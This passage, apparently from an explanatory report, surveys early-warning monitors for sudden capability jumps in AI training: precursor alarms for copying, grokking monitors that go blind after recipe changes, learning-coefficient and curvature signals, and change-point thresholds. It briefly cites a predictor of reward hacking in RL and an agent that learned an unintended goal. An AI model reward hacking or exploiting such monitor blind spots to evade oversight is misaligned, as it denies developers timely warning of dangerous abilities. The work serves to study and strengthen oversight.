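Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, in new settings. All ten runs with a wider model and fewer repetitions fell within the interval, as did nine of ten runs in a different artificial language. Public models give some support too. In five Pythia models, the previous-token heads were already well above their starting level at the last checkpoint before copying appeared. Two generations of OLMo, another open model family, showed the same order. But public checkpoints are far apart, and all the Pythia models made the jump at about the same point in training, so we can't tell from them whether the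 method works for single runs.

The fixed delay of 975 steps turned out to be fragile. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and ability grew 2.27 times, and halving the batch size had nearly the same effect. The ratio held up better. In 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way from the start of training to the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a multiplier:

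step of emergence ≈ 1.19 × step of alarm

The new interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and all five runs in a last blind test at another learning rate fell inside it. But this interval is much wider than the earlier one. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole range of the original 30 runs. Most of the precision came from calibrating on runs with the same settings, and a developer training one very large model doesn't have such runs.

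### When the precursor appears without the ability

An alarm that sounds before every jump may also sound when no jump is coming, so Howe tested it on 15 runs in which copying could not develop. Ten used the usual language without any repeated passages, and five used a model with only one layer. The alarm did not sound in any of them. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the first ten runs anyway. They did not, because the next token in that language depends only on the current one, and information about the previous token would not have improved the model's predictions.

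Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so previous-token heads are useful without copying. In all ten runs where copying could not develop, this precursor still appeared on time and triggered the alarm, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The repaired alarm sounded only if the previous-token score and an early, partial improvement in copying both passed their thresholds in the same test. Howe had settled on this rule before the trap experiment. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. For the ten runs where copying did develop, its ranking was perfect and its median lead was 1,900 steps. Both signals were needed, since the partial improvement alone also set off premature alarms in two of those ten runs.

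Ten runs without an alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. The combined rule gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs, which lowers that limit to about 9%, but only if easy and hard cases are pooled. A team would need about 59 blocked runs without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

### Quiet monitors that went blind

Howe's grokking experiments covered 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Some runs used interventions that changed the time of generalisation by a factor of up to 100. On the digit task, the best monitor combined several features of the network. Its median lead in runs with the ordinary training recipe was 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising. It gave no false alarms on blocked runs.

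The monitor withheld its alarm partly on the basis of the overall size of the network's parameters, which normally shrinks as a network approaches generalisation, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. Howe then tested the monitor on runs with a changed training recipe that held this size at a level where ordinary networks never generalise. The networks generalised anyway, and the monitor no longer gave advance warning. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave useful warning, but it was more likely to raise false alarms on runs that looked promising and never generalised.

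This trade-off is awkward for any team that tunes an alarm on its own past runs. The features that best separate real events from false ones may be specific to the old training recipe, and developers often change recipes. If the alarm stays silent after a change, either nothing is happening or the alarm no longer works. Howe combined the simple probe with a range of parameter sizes taken from earlier research on the mechanism instead of from the monitor's own training runs. This recovered most of the lead, 12,400 steps, with no missed events.

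In the arithmetic runs, nothing kept false alarms below 5%. Some blocked networks built the complete internal structure for the task but still failed to generalise, and they looked more advanced than successful networks did shortly before jumping. Fresh tests showed that a probe that didn't require knowing the mechanism in advance mostly detected Howe's own interventions, although it had initially seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps.

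### What a team would need to know about a dangerous ability

Howe acknowledges that the work covers only one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages and in public models with up to about a billion parameters. The method is for abilities that someone has already named and found a precursor for. To use it on the ability to break into computer systems, for example, a team would need a lot of knowledge that it probably doesn't have yet.

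Dating the event would require a test with a fixed pass mark. Howe at first dated events by when a run reached half of its own maximum score, but a single outlier late in training was enough to spoil that definition.

A team watching for a precursor would also need to know how the model carries out the task. Researchers found the previous-token head by studying models that could already copy, but a team hoping for a warning has no finished model to study. A smaller model, or a copy fine-tuned on the task, might substitute if the large model later learns the task in the same way, but it may not. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports cases in which a network's scores showed grokking although the expected circuit had not formed, so an alarm tied to that circuit would have missed them. Without a precursor, a monitor can only estimate the current level of the behaviour, as *Trait-space Monitoring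 for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* did, with a median lead of zero.

The team would then have to find out what else the precursor is useful for. Suppose a model can't attack a program until it can trace how that program handles outside input. Tracing also helps with ordinary debugging, so almost any model trained to write code would learn it, just as previous-token heads appeared in the trap language. An alarm based on tracing alone would go off in nearly all of these runs, so the team would have to combine tracing with a measure closer to the attack itself, such as partial success on simple exploits.

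Checking the false-alarm rate would require blocked runs, in which the ability can't develop. Howe blocked copying by removing the repeated passages. It is much harder to remove everything that might teach a model to attack software and still teach it to program. Developers of the largest models also typically have only one run, so the blocked runs would have to use much smaller models, and their false-alarm rate might not carry over to the largest ones.

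Finally, the team would need to know how long the gap is between precursor and ability, and to measure it again after any change to the training recipe that alters the speed of learning. The team can't simply reuse Howe's multiplier, because it comes from one ability and has no explanation so far. It also counts from the first step of training. If an ability first appears during RL, after months of pretraining, it isn't clear where the count should begin. Suppose the alarm sounds ten days into RL, after 90 days of pretraining. The multiplier predicts that the ability will appear about two days later if the count starts with RL, but 19 days later if it starts with pretraining.

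## General internal warning signals when no precursor is known

A precursor alarm works only if someone has identified the dangerous ability and learned how models carry it out. Some researchers have therefore looked for signals that might come before a sudden gain in any ability. They borrow mostly from physics, ecology and climate science, where a slow change in conditions can also lead to an abrupt shift. Nearly all tests of these signals so far have used small networks.

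### Phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the character of a whole system when some condition, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Only some transitions show warning signs beforehand. As an iron magnet is heated toward the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, it weakens steadily and its fluctuations grow. Water, by contrast, looks much the same just above freezing as it did when it was a few degrees warmer.

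For a neural network, the phases would be different ways of solving a task, such as memorising answers and calculating them, and the amount of training would take the place of temperature. The comparison is loose, because a network in training never settles into equilibrium as a glass of water does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure. It cites controlled experiments in which many attention heads had a sharp combined effect on copying, although each head improved gradually, so monitoring any single head would not have revealed a sudden change.

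### How more data can make a learner switch solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives the idea of a phase a precise meaning. It describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the parameters at once and gives more weight to settings that fit the data better. A group of similar settings, which amounts to one solution, can win a large total weight by fitting very well or by containing a great many settings that fit fairly well. The theory expresses this as a free energy, and the learner prefers the solution with the lowest:

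free energy ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss, and the logarithm is natural. *λ* is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures the solution's complexity. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within some margin of the best one shrinks roughly as the margin to the power *λ*, so simpler solutions occupy much more volume when the margin is small. Making the margin ten times stricter cuts the volume by a factor of 100,000 when *λ* is 5, and by a factor of 10²⁰ when *λ* is 20.

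Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a *λ* of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a *λ* of 20.

| Examples seen | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 1,347.4 | 1,359.5 | 180,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 14,000 | 1,447.7 | 1,450.9 | 25 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 15,000 | 1,548.1 | 1,542.3 | 320 to 1 for the complex solution |
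| 16,000 | 1,648.4 | 1,633.6 | 2.7 million to 1 for the complex solution |

The preference switches to the complex solution at about 14,400 examples, although the source of the data never changes. The complex solution's advantage in fit grows in proportion to *n*, while the penalty for its complexity grows only as log *n*, so the advantage eventually exceeds the penalty. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy.

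This makes the jump hard to predict. At 13,000 examples, the learner still has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, and neither has begun to change. To calculate the switching point, a team would also need the loss and LLC of a solution the learner hasn't found yet.

Real training adjusts a single set of parameters step by step, so it may switch later than the ideal learner or never find the better solution. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to RL in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, and they describe the exact relationship between the ideal learner and ordinary training as an open problem. Their version replaces the loss with regret, which is the gap between the reward the best possible policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) would earn and the reward the current policy earns. Their main proof also assumes that no single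 episode can earn more than the best policy's expected reward from the same starting point, which excludes games where good luck can push the reward above that level.

### Estimating the LLC

To estimate the LLC of a checkpoint, researchers start from its saved parameters and run a noisy form of training that wanders around them but keeps getting pulled back. They then measure how much worse the model performs, on average, while it wanders:

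estimated *λ* = *nβ* × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

The constant *β* controls how strongly the loss limits the wandering. Small changes to the parameters raise the average loss more for a complex solution than for a simple one. Elliott and colleagues set *nβ* to 1,000, so an LLC of 28 means the regret rose by 0.028 on average.

Each estimate took five runs of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 game levels per step, or 144 million levels for one checkpoint. The agent itself needed only about 1,000 training steps to make its first major change of strategy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the estimate as feasible for large models, but repeating it at hundreds of checkpoints would take a lot of compute.

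The estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) also depends on the settings of the noisy training used to explore around a checkpoint. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the noisy training may improve the model, or drift so far that the policy is no better than a generic one. If the pull is too strong, the loss barely changes and noise dominates the estimate. A team that changed these settings partway through the main training run could see the estimated LLC jump with no change in the model.

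### Does the LLC ever move first?

The best-known evidence on language models comes from Hoogland and colleagues, who tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) in transformers during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the LLC curve changed at the same points as recognisable events in the models' development, such as attention heads taking on specialised roles. The researchers matched these changes to events only after training, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

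Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a much simpler problem, a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese is 1, multiplied by a discount factor for every step after the first, so with a factor of 0.98 a ten-step route earns about 0.83. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly instead of estimating it from noisy scores.

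The agent usually passed through three phases, with long plateaus and quick changes between them. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the local learning coefficient (LLC) across 25 runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 ± 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 ± 47 |
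| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

At each phase change, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". This fits the theory well, since each better policy was also more complex. In the second phase, the mouse pursues a different goal from the one its designers presumably intended, so a jump can change a model's goal as well as its performance.

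But the staircases moved together. Elliott and colleagues don't report any lead, and there is little reason to expect one, because the LLC describes the model's current solution. It might still move first if the model's internal structure changed before its behaviour did. They suggest looking for such hidden structure by estimating the LLC separately for parts of a network, as other researchers have done in transformers. In the third phase of their own runs, the LLC did change without any change in behaviour, but it drifted down, which is the wrong direction for a warning, as training found simpler ways to represent the same policy.

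For timing the jump, the training settings were more useful than the LLC. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of training steps before the agent moved from the first phase to the second:

steps ≈ −180 + 688*α* + 15.1*h*

*α* is the share of episodes with the cheese in a random square, and *h* is 1 divided by (1 − the discount factor). For the main experiment, *α* is 0.6 and *h* is 50, which gives about 990 steps. The formula was off by at most about 9% on the runs used to fit it. Like the formula for induction heads, it depends on having seen the same jump many times. With a discount factor of 0.99 and *α* at 0.6 or 0.7, one jump disappeared and agents went directly from the first phase to the third.

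### Critical slowing down

After a small push, a ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom of a shallow bowl than a steep one. If the bowl slowly flattens until the ball can escape, the ball returns more and more slowly before it does. This is critical slowing down, which Scheffer and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2009 as a possible warning of sudden shifts in ecosystems and the climate. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) explains how to detect it without pushing the system, by checking whether natural fluctuations get larger and each measurement becomes more similar to the one before it.

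In the simplest model, a fraction *φ* of each deviation from the average survives to the next time step, and then fresh noise arrives. *φ* is the autocorrelation, and the variance of the series is the variance of the noise multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *φ*²)

| *φ* | Share of a disturbance left after 10 steps | Variance, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.3 |
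| 0.99 | 90% | 50 |

This is attractive for monitoring because it requires no theory of the ability, only regular measurements. But most of the rise comes late, when it is hardest to measure. At a *φ* of 0.99, successive values are so strongly correlated that 1,000 of them estimate the variance only about as well as ten independent ones, with a standard error of around 45%.

Training also produces false signs of slowing. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss surface, *φ* is roughly 1 − *ηh*, where *η* is the learning rate and *h* now stands for the curvature of the valley. If *ηh* is 0.1, *φ* is 0.9. Halving either the learning rate or the curvature raises *φ* to 0.95, but only a drop in curvature means that the valley is flattening. A team can tell the two apart by the variance, which roughly doubles when the curvature halves and roughly halves when the learning rate does. Since developers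 routinely lower the learning rate during a run, a monitor that tracked autocorrelation alone would raise false alarms.

The more serious limitation is that many jumps don't involve a flattening valley. In the example with two solutions, the simple one stays exactly as stable as before, and the learner switches because the other has become better. Freezing works in a similar way. A jump that depends on a lucky discovery, such as an RL agent's first success on a hard puzzle, may also give no warning of this kind.

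A jump can also start from a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat in most directions but slopes down in a few. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes theoretical work on simplified networks whose training passes from one saddle to the next, with long plateaus between drops in the loss. The part of the network that will eventually solve the task starts out tiny and grows exponentially. If it begins at a millionth of its final size and grows by 0.1% per step, it takes about 9,200 steps to reach 1% of that size, which is still easy to overlook, and only another 4,600 to reach full size. On a logarithmic plot, this growth would be a straight line from the start, which researchers could extend to predict the jump. But they would have to know which part of the network to plot, and the noise of training might well hide the growth at first.

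Direct tests of critical slowing down in neural networks are hard to find. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes closest, and links its results to Scheffer and colleagues. It uses spectral entropy, which is high when variation is spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In ten runs that grokked, the time left before grokking shrank as the entropy fell towards a critical value:

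time left = *C* × (entropy − critical entropy)^1.65

In the formula, halving the entropy's distance from the critical value cuts the remaining time by about two thirds. The entropy therefore approached that value faster and faster, but this acceleration doesn't show whether the network was recovering more slowly from small disturbances. The formula explained 54% of the variation in the remaining time.

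The mean warning was about 12,000 steps, roughly half the training budget. But the researchers counted it from the first moment a prediction was within 20% of the true value, which nobody could identify during a live run. The fit also used only runs that grokked, so it can't show how entropy behaves in runs that never grok.

### Curvature and coordinated change

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* proposes a signal called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training updates matters. The model is updated on a small batch of training examples, *A*, and then on another, *B*. Separately, from the same starting parameters, it is updated on *B* and then *A*. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of parameters, divided by the product of the sizes of the two updates. The order makes no difference on a perfectly even slope,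 and a large defect means that the loss surface has become strongly curved.

The tests used two tasks besides modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions. In the bracket task, a model tracks how deeply a string of brackets is nested. A run triggered the alarm when its defect rose above 20 and above ten times its starting level. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 bracket runs that grokked.

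Evidence also suggests that the defect is involved in grokking. Changes that increased the defect made grokking come about 32% sooner on SCAN and about 50% sooner on the brackets task, but not sooner in modular arithmetic. Suppressing the corresponding part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks.

The lead times look spectacular, at 90 to 97% of the whole wait when the learning rate was low. But that means the alarm sounded in the first 3 to 10% of the wait, so it said very little about when grokking would come. A fitted formula for the SCAN runs has the same weakness:

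lead time = 0.149 × (step of grokking)^1.18

Under this formula, an alarm at step 1,500 is compatible with grokking at about step 5,000 or at about step 29,000. For the slowest run, which took about 115,000 steps, the formula gives a lead time longer than the run itself. The defect is better treated as a sign that grokking may be possible than as an estimate of when it will happen.

A spectral measure, the share of the parameters' movement that lay along a single direction, did worse on the same tasks. It fell before grokking on the bracket task and in modular arithmetic, but only after grokking on SCAN. An alarm tuned on the first two tasks would have come too late on SCAN.

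Other spectral measures need nothing except the loss on a fixed set of test examples. If a model starts to acquire a skill that many of these examples require, their losses should begin to rise and fall together, perhaps before the average improves. A team can check this by taking the losses from a recent window of training and computing their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair moves together. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the amount of movement along each independent pattern. The participation ratio then estimates how many patterns matter:

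participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

Four eigenvalues of 1 give a ratio of 4. If one is 3.7 and the other three are 0.1, the total is the same but the ratio falls to about 1.2, because nearly all the movement now follows one pattern. Calculating the ratio takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the test examples. It can't detect an ability that none of those examples requires, so someone still has to guess roughly what to look for. A change in the learning rate or one bad batch could also shift many losses at once.

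### A signal that appears in every run

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a small clustering model to a network during training. This probe tries to sort the network's internal states into groups, and it doesn't influence the training. A number *β* describes how fine a distinction the probe makes. When *β* is low, the centres of all the groups sit at the same point. Above a critical value they can separate, a change that mathematicians call a bifurcation:

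critical *β* = 1 / (variance of the internal states in their most variable direction)

The signal is the ratio of *β* to its critical value. In modular addition with ordinary settings, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and grokking came at about step 8,900. Yang notes that the ratio was already well above 1 by step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved. These figures come from three runs.

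The ratio also passed 1 within the first 60 steps in every other run of the main comparison, including three runs without weight decay that had not grokked when they stopped at 50,000 steps. It ended up higher in those three than in the runs that grokked. As an alarm for grokking, it therefore gave a false alarm in all three runs available to test for one. Those runs may not have been long enough to count as true negatives, though, because other runs with weak weight decay took about 147,000 steps to grok.

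Yang argues that the ratio predicts both whether and roughly when grokking will occur if one also knows the strength of the weight decay. The experiments do show that weight decay matters a great deal:

| Weight decay | Ratio passes 1 (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 36 | Not by 50,000 |

But the ratio passed 1 at almost the same step each time, so all the information about timing came from the weight decay. The engineers had chosen the weight decay themselves and could have made the same forecast without the probe.

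The method has a further problem with language models. When Yang attached the probe directly to the internal states of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the ratio started above 1 and never visibly crossed it. The crossing reappeared only in a separate network trained to break those states down into simpler features while the language model stayed fixed. Yang also reports an eight-epoch warning in a model learning from unlabeled images, but that signal came before a collapse in the quality of the model's representations, not a gain.

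### Gradient and weight records

Engineers already log metrics to check that a training run is healthy. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, tested how well such metrics from early in a run predict its outcome. They trained 23,788 small image classifiers with different settings for up to 15 epochs each. Besides loss and accuracy, they recorded how closely the gradients (the directions of the updates) agreed from batch to batch and how fast the overall size of the parameters grew.

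Naik and colleagues' predictor used the first five epochs and the run's settings to explain 92 to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. It ranked a run from the better half above one from the worse half more than 98% of the time. Adding the internal records to the ordinary curves always improved the predictions, though in some cases the improvement was negligible. When they applied a predictor to a different set of images, it still ranked runs fairly well but misjudged their actual accuracy.

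These forecasts are impressive, but they weren't forecasts of jumps. Most of the runs were probably heading for a good or bad result from early on, and the predictor could learn from thousands of similar runs, which the developer of a very large model doesn't have.

*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) studies grokking using little more than a log of the parameters' overall size. In some analyses of the log, a statistic dipped further in every grokking run than in any control run. The dip came while accuracy was rising, so an ordinary test would also have shown the change. The statistic could still help a team that has the log but no test for the new ability.

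For RL on language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a predictor of reward exploitation (also called reward hacking) that uses training records such as the diversity of the model's outputs and how far its behaviour has drifted. Given one case that led to exploitation and one that didn't, the predictor scored the first higher 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which checkpoints someone should review first, but a team that halted training on every high score would often stop unnecessarily.

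### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Lead time | Main weakness found | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC in RL | None shown | Rises with the jump, and also drifts between jumps | 30,000 extra steps per checkpoint | 15-layer image network |
| Spectral entropy | 12,000 steps on average | Explains only half of the variation in timing | One spectrum per check | Small grokking networks |
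| Commutator defect | Up to 97% of the wait | Says little about timing, and gave no warning in one SCAN run | 20 passes through the model per check | 1.5 million parameters |
| Bifurcation ratio | About 8,400 steps | Sounds in runs that don't grok | A small probe trained alongside | One-layer transformer for grokking |
| Parameter-size log | None, as it changes during the rise | Works only for some ways of analysing the log | Almost nothing | One-layer transformer |
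| Early training records | 10 of 15 epochs, for final accuracy | Doesn't predict jumps | Low | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters |

The two longest lead times come from alarms that go off very early in training. An alarm that went off at step 37 of every run would have an excellent lead time but would be useless. A useful signal must narrow the range of times when the jump could happen, as Howe's precursor alarm did for copying, and must not go off in runs with no jump. None of these general signals has met both criteria. Howe's probe that needed no known mechanism also looked impressive until Howe ran new tests.

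The computation required rules out fewer of these signals than one might expect. Measuring the commutator defect every 100 to 500 steps adds between 4 and 20% to the computation, and measuring it less often would make that negligible, though a very large model would need memory for extra copies of its parameters. The small size of the models studied is a bigger concern. Networks with 1.5 million parameters that train repeatedly on a few thousand examples differ greatly from a frontier model that learns thousands of skills at once. Some part of a frontier model is probably always going through a transition, so a signal that responds to every transition might always be active.

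Even with a reliable general signal, a team wouldn't know which ability was about to change. That evidence wouldn't justify stopping the run, but it would be reasonable to save more checkpoints and run a wide set of tests. For now, developers could record the signals that take little compute to measure on every run. When test scores jump, they could check whether any of the signals had moved beforehand, and settle on a rule to try on the next run.

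## Setting the alarm and the interval between tests

Whatever a team measures, it has to decide how large a departure should raise an alarm and how often to test. Industrial quality control has dealt with the same questions for decades, and its calculations also apply to learning curves if the team allows for the curves' messier noise.

### Adding up small departures

Test scores vary by chance, so one slightly high score means little, but several in a row may mean a lot. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that decides when a noisy series has changed its level or slope. One standard method is the cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each test, the team works out *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the expected curve, such as one fitted to earlier points of an RL run. It then updates a running total, *S*, which starts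 at zero:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *z* − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S* rises above a threshold *h*. Subtracting *k* each time pulls *S* back towards zero when nothing has changed. Because *S* can't go below zero, earlier poor results don't cancel out a later gain. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the gain the team most wants to catch, measured in standard deviations. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, no other rule with the same average time between false alarms catches a gain of that size faster.

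In the invented series below, one standard deviation is 0.01, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5. The model's true pass rate is above the expected curve from test 5 onwards.

| Test | Expected | Measured | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.404 | 0.396 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.419 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.412 | 0.414 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.430 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.420 | 0.441 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
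| 7 | 0.424 | 0.430 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.428 | 0.447 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0.432 | 0.449 | 1.7 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single result was more than 2.1 standard deviations above the curve, so an alarm set at three would not have gone off. The rule also roughly dates the change to the test after *S* was last at zero. Here that is test 3, which is two tests too early.

With these settings, the rule gives an average of 930.89 tests between false alarms and takes 10.38 tests to catch a lasting gain of one standard deviation, according to *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the statistics software SAS. Bourazas gives an approximation that comes close to both figures:

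tests until an alarm ≈ (e^*x* − *x* − 1) / (2*k*²), where *x* = 2*k*(*h* + 1.166)

With no gain, *x* is 6.166 and the formula gives 938 tests. For a gain of one standard deviation, the formula uses *k* minus the gain instead of *k* and gives 10.3 tests.

A team can also detect falls by running a second, mirror-image sum, but false alarms then come twice as often. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this two-sided version with an alarm that sounds whenever a single result is more than three standard deviations from the curve.

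| True change (standard deviations) | Cumulative sum: average tests until an alarm | Single limit: average tests until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The single limit detects large jumps faster, and the cumulative sum detects small gains much faster. According to the chapter, engineers often use both. At worst, the combination would raise a false alarm about every 200 tests.

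All these figures assume that the expected curve is exactly right. If it is half a standard deviation too low, the one-sided rule gives a false alarm every 38 tests instead of every 931. In the large RL runs by Khatri and colleagues, half a standard deviation of sampling noise was at most 0.002 in the pass rate, a tenth of the error margin they allowed for their fitted curves. One remedy is to raise *k* from 0.5 to 5.5 so that curve errors within that margin don't add false alarms, but the pass rate then has to be 0.024 above the curve for the rule to detect the gain in about ten tests.

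### A hundred metrics at once

A team that tracks 100 independent metrics with this rule will get a false alarm about every nine rounds of testing, because 931 divided by 100 is 9.3. The team can return to one false alarm every 931 rounds by raising the threshold *h* until each metric averages 93,100 tests between false alarms. The formula gives an *h* of about 9.6. At that threshold, a gain of one standard deviation takes 19.5 tests to catch instead of 10.4. The delay less than doubles while false alarms become a hundred times rarer, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with *h* and the delay grows only linearly.

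The metrics don't all need the same threshold. If the team keeps *h* at 5 for the five most dangerous abilities and uses 9.6 for the other 95, it will get a false alarm about once every 156 rounds and still catch gains in those five as quickly as before.

Averaging related metrics also reduces the number of alarms. Suppose ten equally noisy metrics depend on one skill, and all of them gain one standard deviation. Their average gains about 3.2 of its own standard deviations, because averaging cancels much of the noise, and the rule detects the gain in two or three tests. But if only one of the ten improves, the rule takes roughly 95 tests to raise an alarm on the average. A team should therefore average only metrics that it expects to improve together.

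Metrics from the same model are rarely independent. One odd checkpoint can raise dozens of scores at once, so false alarms tend to cluster, and a threshold of 9.6 is probably stricter than necessary.

### What the rules assume about noise

Successive results are also correlated, which is a bigger problem. Bourazas considers a rule that gives 200 tests between false alarms when the noise is independent. A correlation of 0.5 between consecutive results cuts that to 38. Learning curves are likely to have such correlations, since neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training and teams often reuse the same questions.

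The usual remedy is to subtract from each departure the part predictable from the previous one, then apply the rule to what remains. This restores the false-alarm rate but also removes part of any lasting gain. At a correlation of 0.5, with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5, detecting a gain of one standard deviation would take more than 25 tests.

Noise also changes during a run. With 1,000 independent attempts, the standard deviation of a measured pass rate is 0.3 percentage points when the true rate is 1%, and 1.6 points when it is 50%. A team that kept using the early figure would soon get frequent false alarms. In Bourazas's example, just doubling the standard deviation cuts the time between false alarms from 200 tests to about 15. The team should recalculate the standard deviation from the expected pass rate at each test.

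When successes are very rare, it is better to count them directly. To catch a rise from an average of three successes per test to six, as in the earlier example with 6,000 attempts, the count version of the rule adds each test's successes to a running total and subtracts 3 / ln 2, or about 4.33. With the threshold at 10, false alarms are at least 1,000 tests apart on average, and the rule catches the doubling in about seven tests. That still takes 42,000 attempts, but the team can spread them over seven checkpoints.

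*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) presents a different method, which calculates the probability that a change has happened. The method tracks every possible run length, meaning the number of tests since the last change. For each run length, it predicts the next result using only the results since that change, and run lengths that predict well become more probable. The team must set the hazard, which is the chance of a change at any given test before seeing the result. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains that a larger hazard makes the method more sensitive.

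Suppose results have stayed close to the expected curve, the hazard is 1 in 100, and a change would typically move the level to about three standard deviations above or below the curve. In a simplified one-step calculation, the probability of a change is 15% after a result three standard deviations above the curve and 81% after a result four above. If the hazard were 1 in 1,000, the probability after a result four above would be only 30%.

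This method doesn't require the team to choose a size of gain in advance. But *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out that it assumes the results between two changes are independent and come from the same distribution. An RL curve breaks both assumptions, because its successive results are correlated and its average rises even when nothing unusual happens. The method might therefore report repeated changes during a normal climb if the team applies it to raw scores. Using each score's difference from the expected curve removes the trend but not the correlation.

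The textbook thresholds are therefore only a starting point, and the team has to check them on past runs, including some in which the ability can't appear. Howe chose thresholds on one set of runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and then scored them on others. Thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic did not work for digit recognition, nor did the reverse, so a team may need to set *h* again for each kind of training.

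### Restarts, data changes and bugs

Engineers restart long runs after hardware failures, change the data mixture, and fix bugs in the training or testing code. Any of these can shift a score from one test to the next in a way that looks like an abrupt capability gain.

A simple safeguard is to test the same old checkpoint in every round. Its parameters never change, so its score should vary only by chance. If its score rises along with the current model's, something in the test has changed, such as the prompt, the time limit or the program that grades the answers.

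If the old checkpoint's score stays level, the model itself has probably changed. To find out whether a new setting was responsible, the team can return to the last checkpoint before the change and train two copies, one with the new setting and one without. If only the first copy's score jumps, the setting probably caused it. The jump could still be harmful, since a new data mixture can teach a dangerous skill. Engineers must record the step at which they made each change for this comparison to be possible.

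After a change of settings, the team needs a new expected curve. An average of 16 independent results has a standard error equal to a quarter of the standard deviation of a single result. If the new curve is too low by that much, false alarms come every 142 tests instead of every 931, so a wide limit on individual results is safer until more results arrive. Redrawing the curve can also hide a gain that came with the restart, so the team should compare the first new results with the old forecast before discarding that forecast.

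*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes starting *S* at half of *h* instead of zero, which makes the cumulative sum more sensitive just after a restart. With *h* at 5, this cuts the delay in detecting a gain of one standard deviation from 10.4 tests to 6.35, and the two-sided rule still averages 430 tests between false alarms. This is useful when the team has just tried to correct a problem and wants to know quickly if it has returned.

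### The wait between tests

The delay before an alarm is the sum of the wait for the next test, the time that test takes to run, and the time taken by any further tests the alarm rule requires. Suppose a pass rate rises evenly by ten standard deviations over 50 training steps, starting just after a test at step 1,000. Each test takes the same time as 30 training steps, training continues while it runs, and the alarm sounds when one result is more than three standard deviations above the curve.

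| Interval between tests | First checkpoint above the limit | Alarm | Position relative to the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | Step 1,100 | Step 1,130 | 80 steps after it ends |
| 10 steps | Step 1,020 | Step 1,050 | As it ends |
| 1 step | Step 1,016 | Step 1,046 | 4 steps before it ends |

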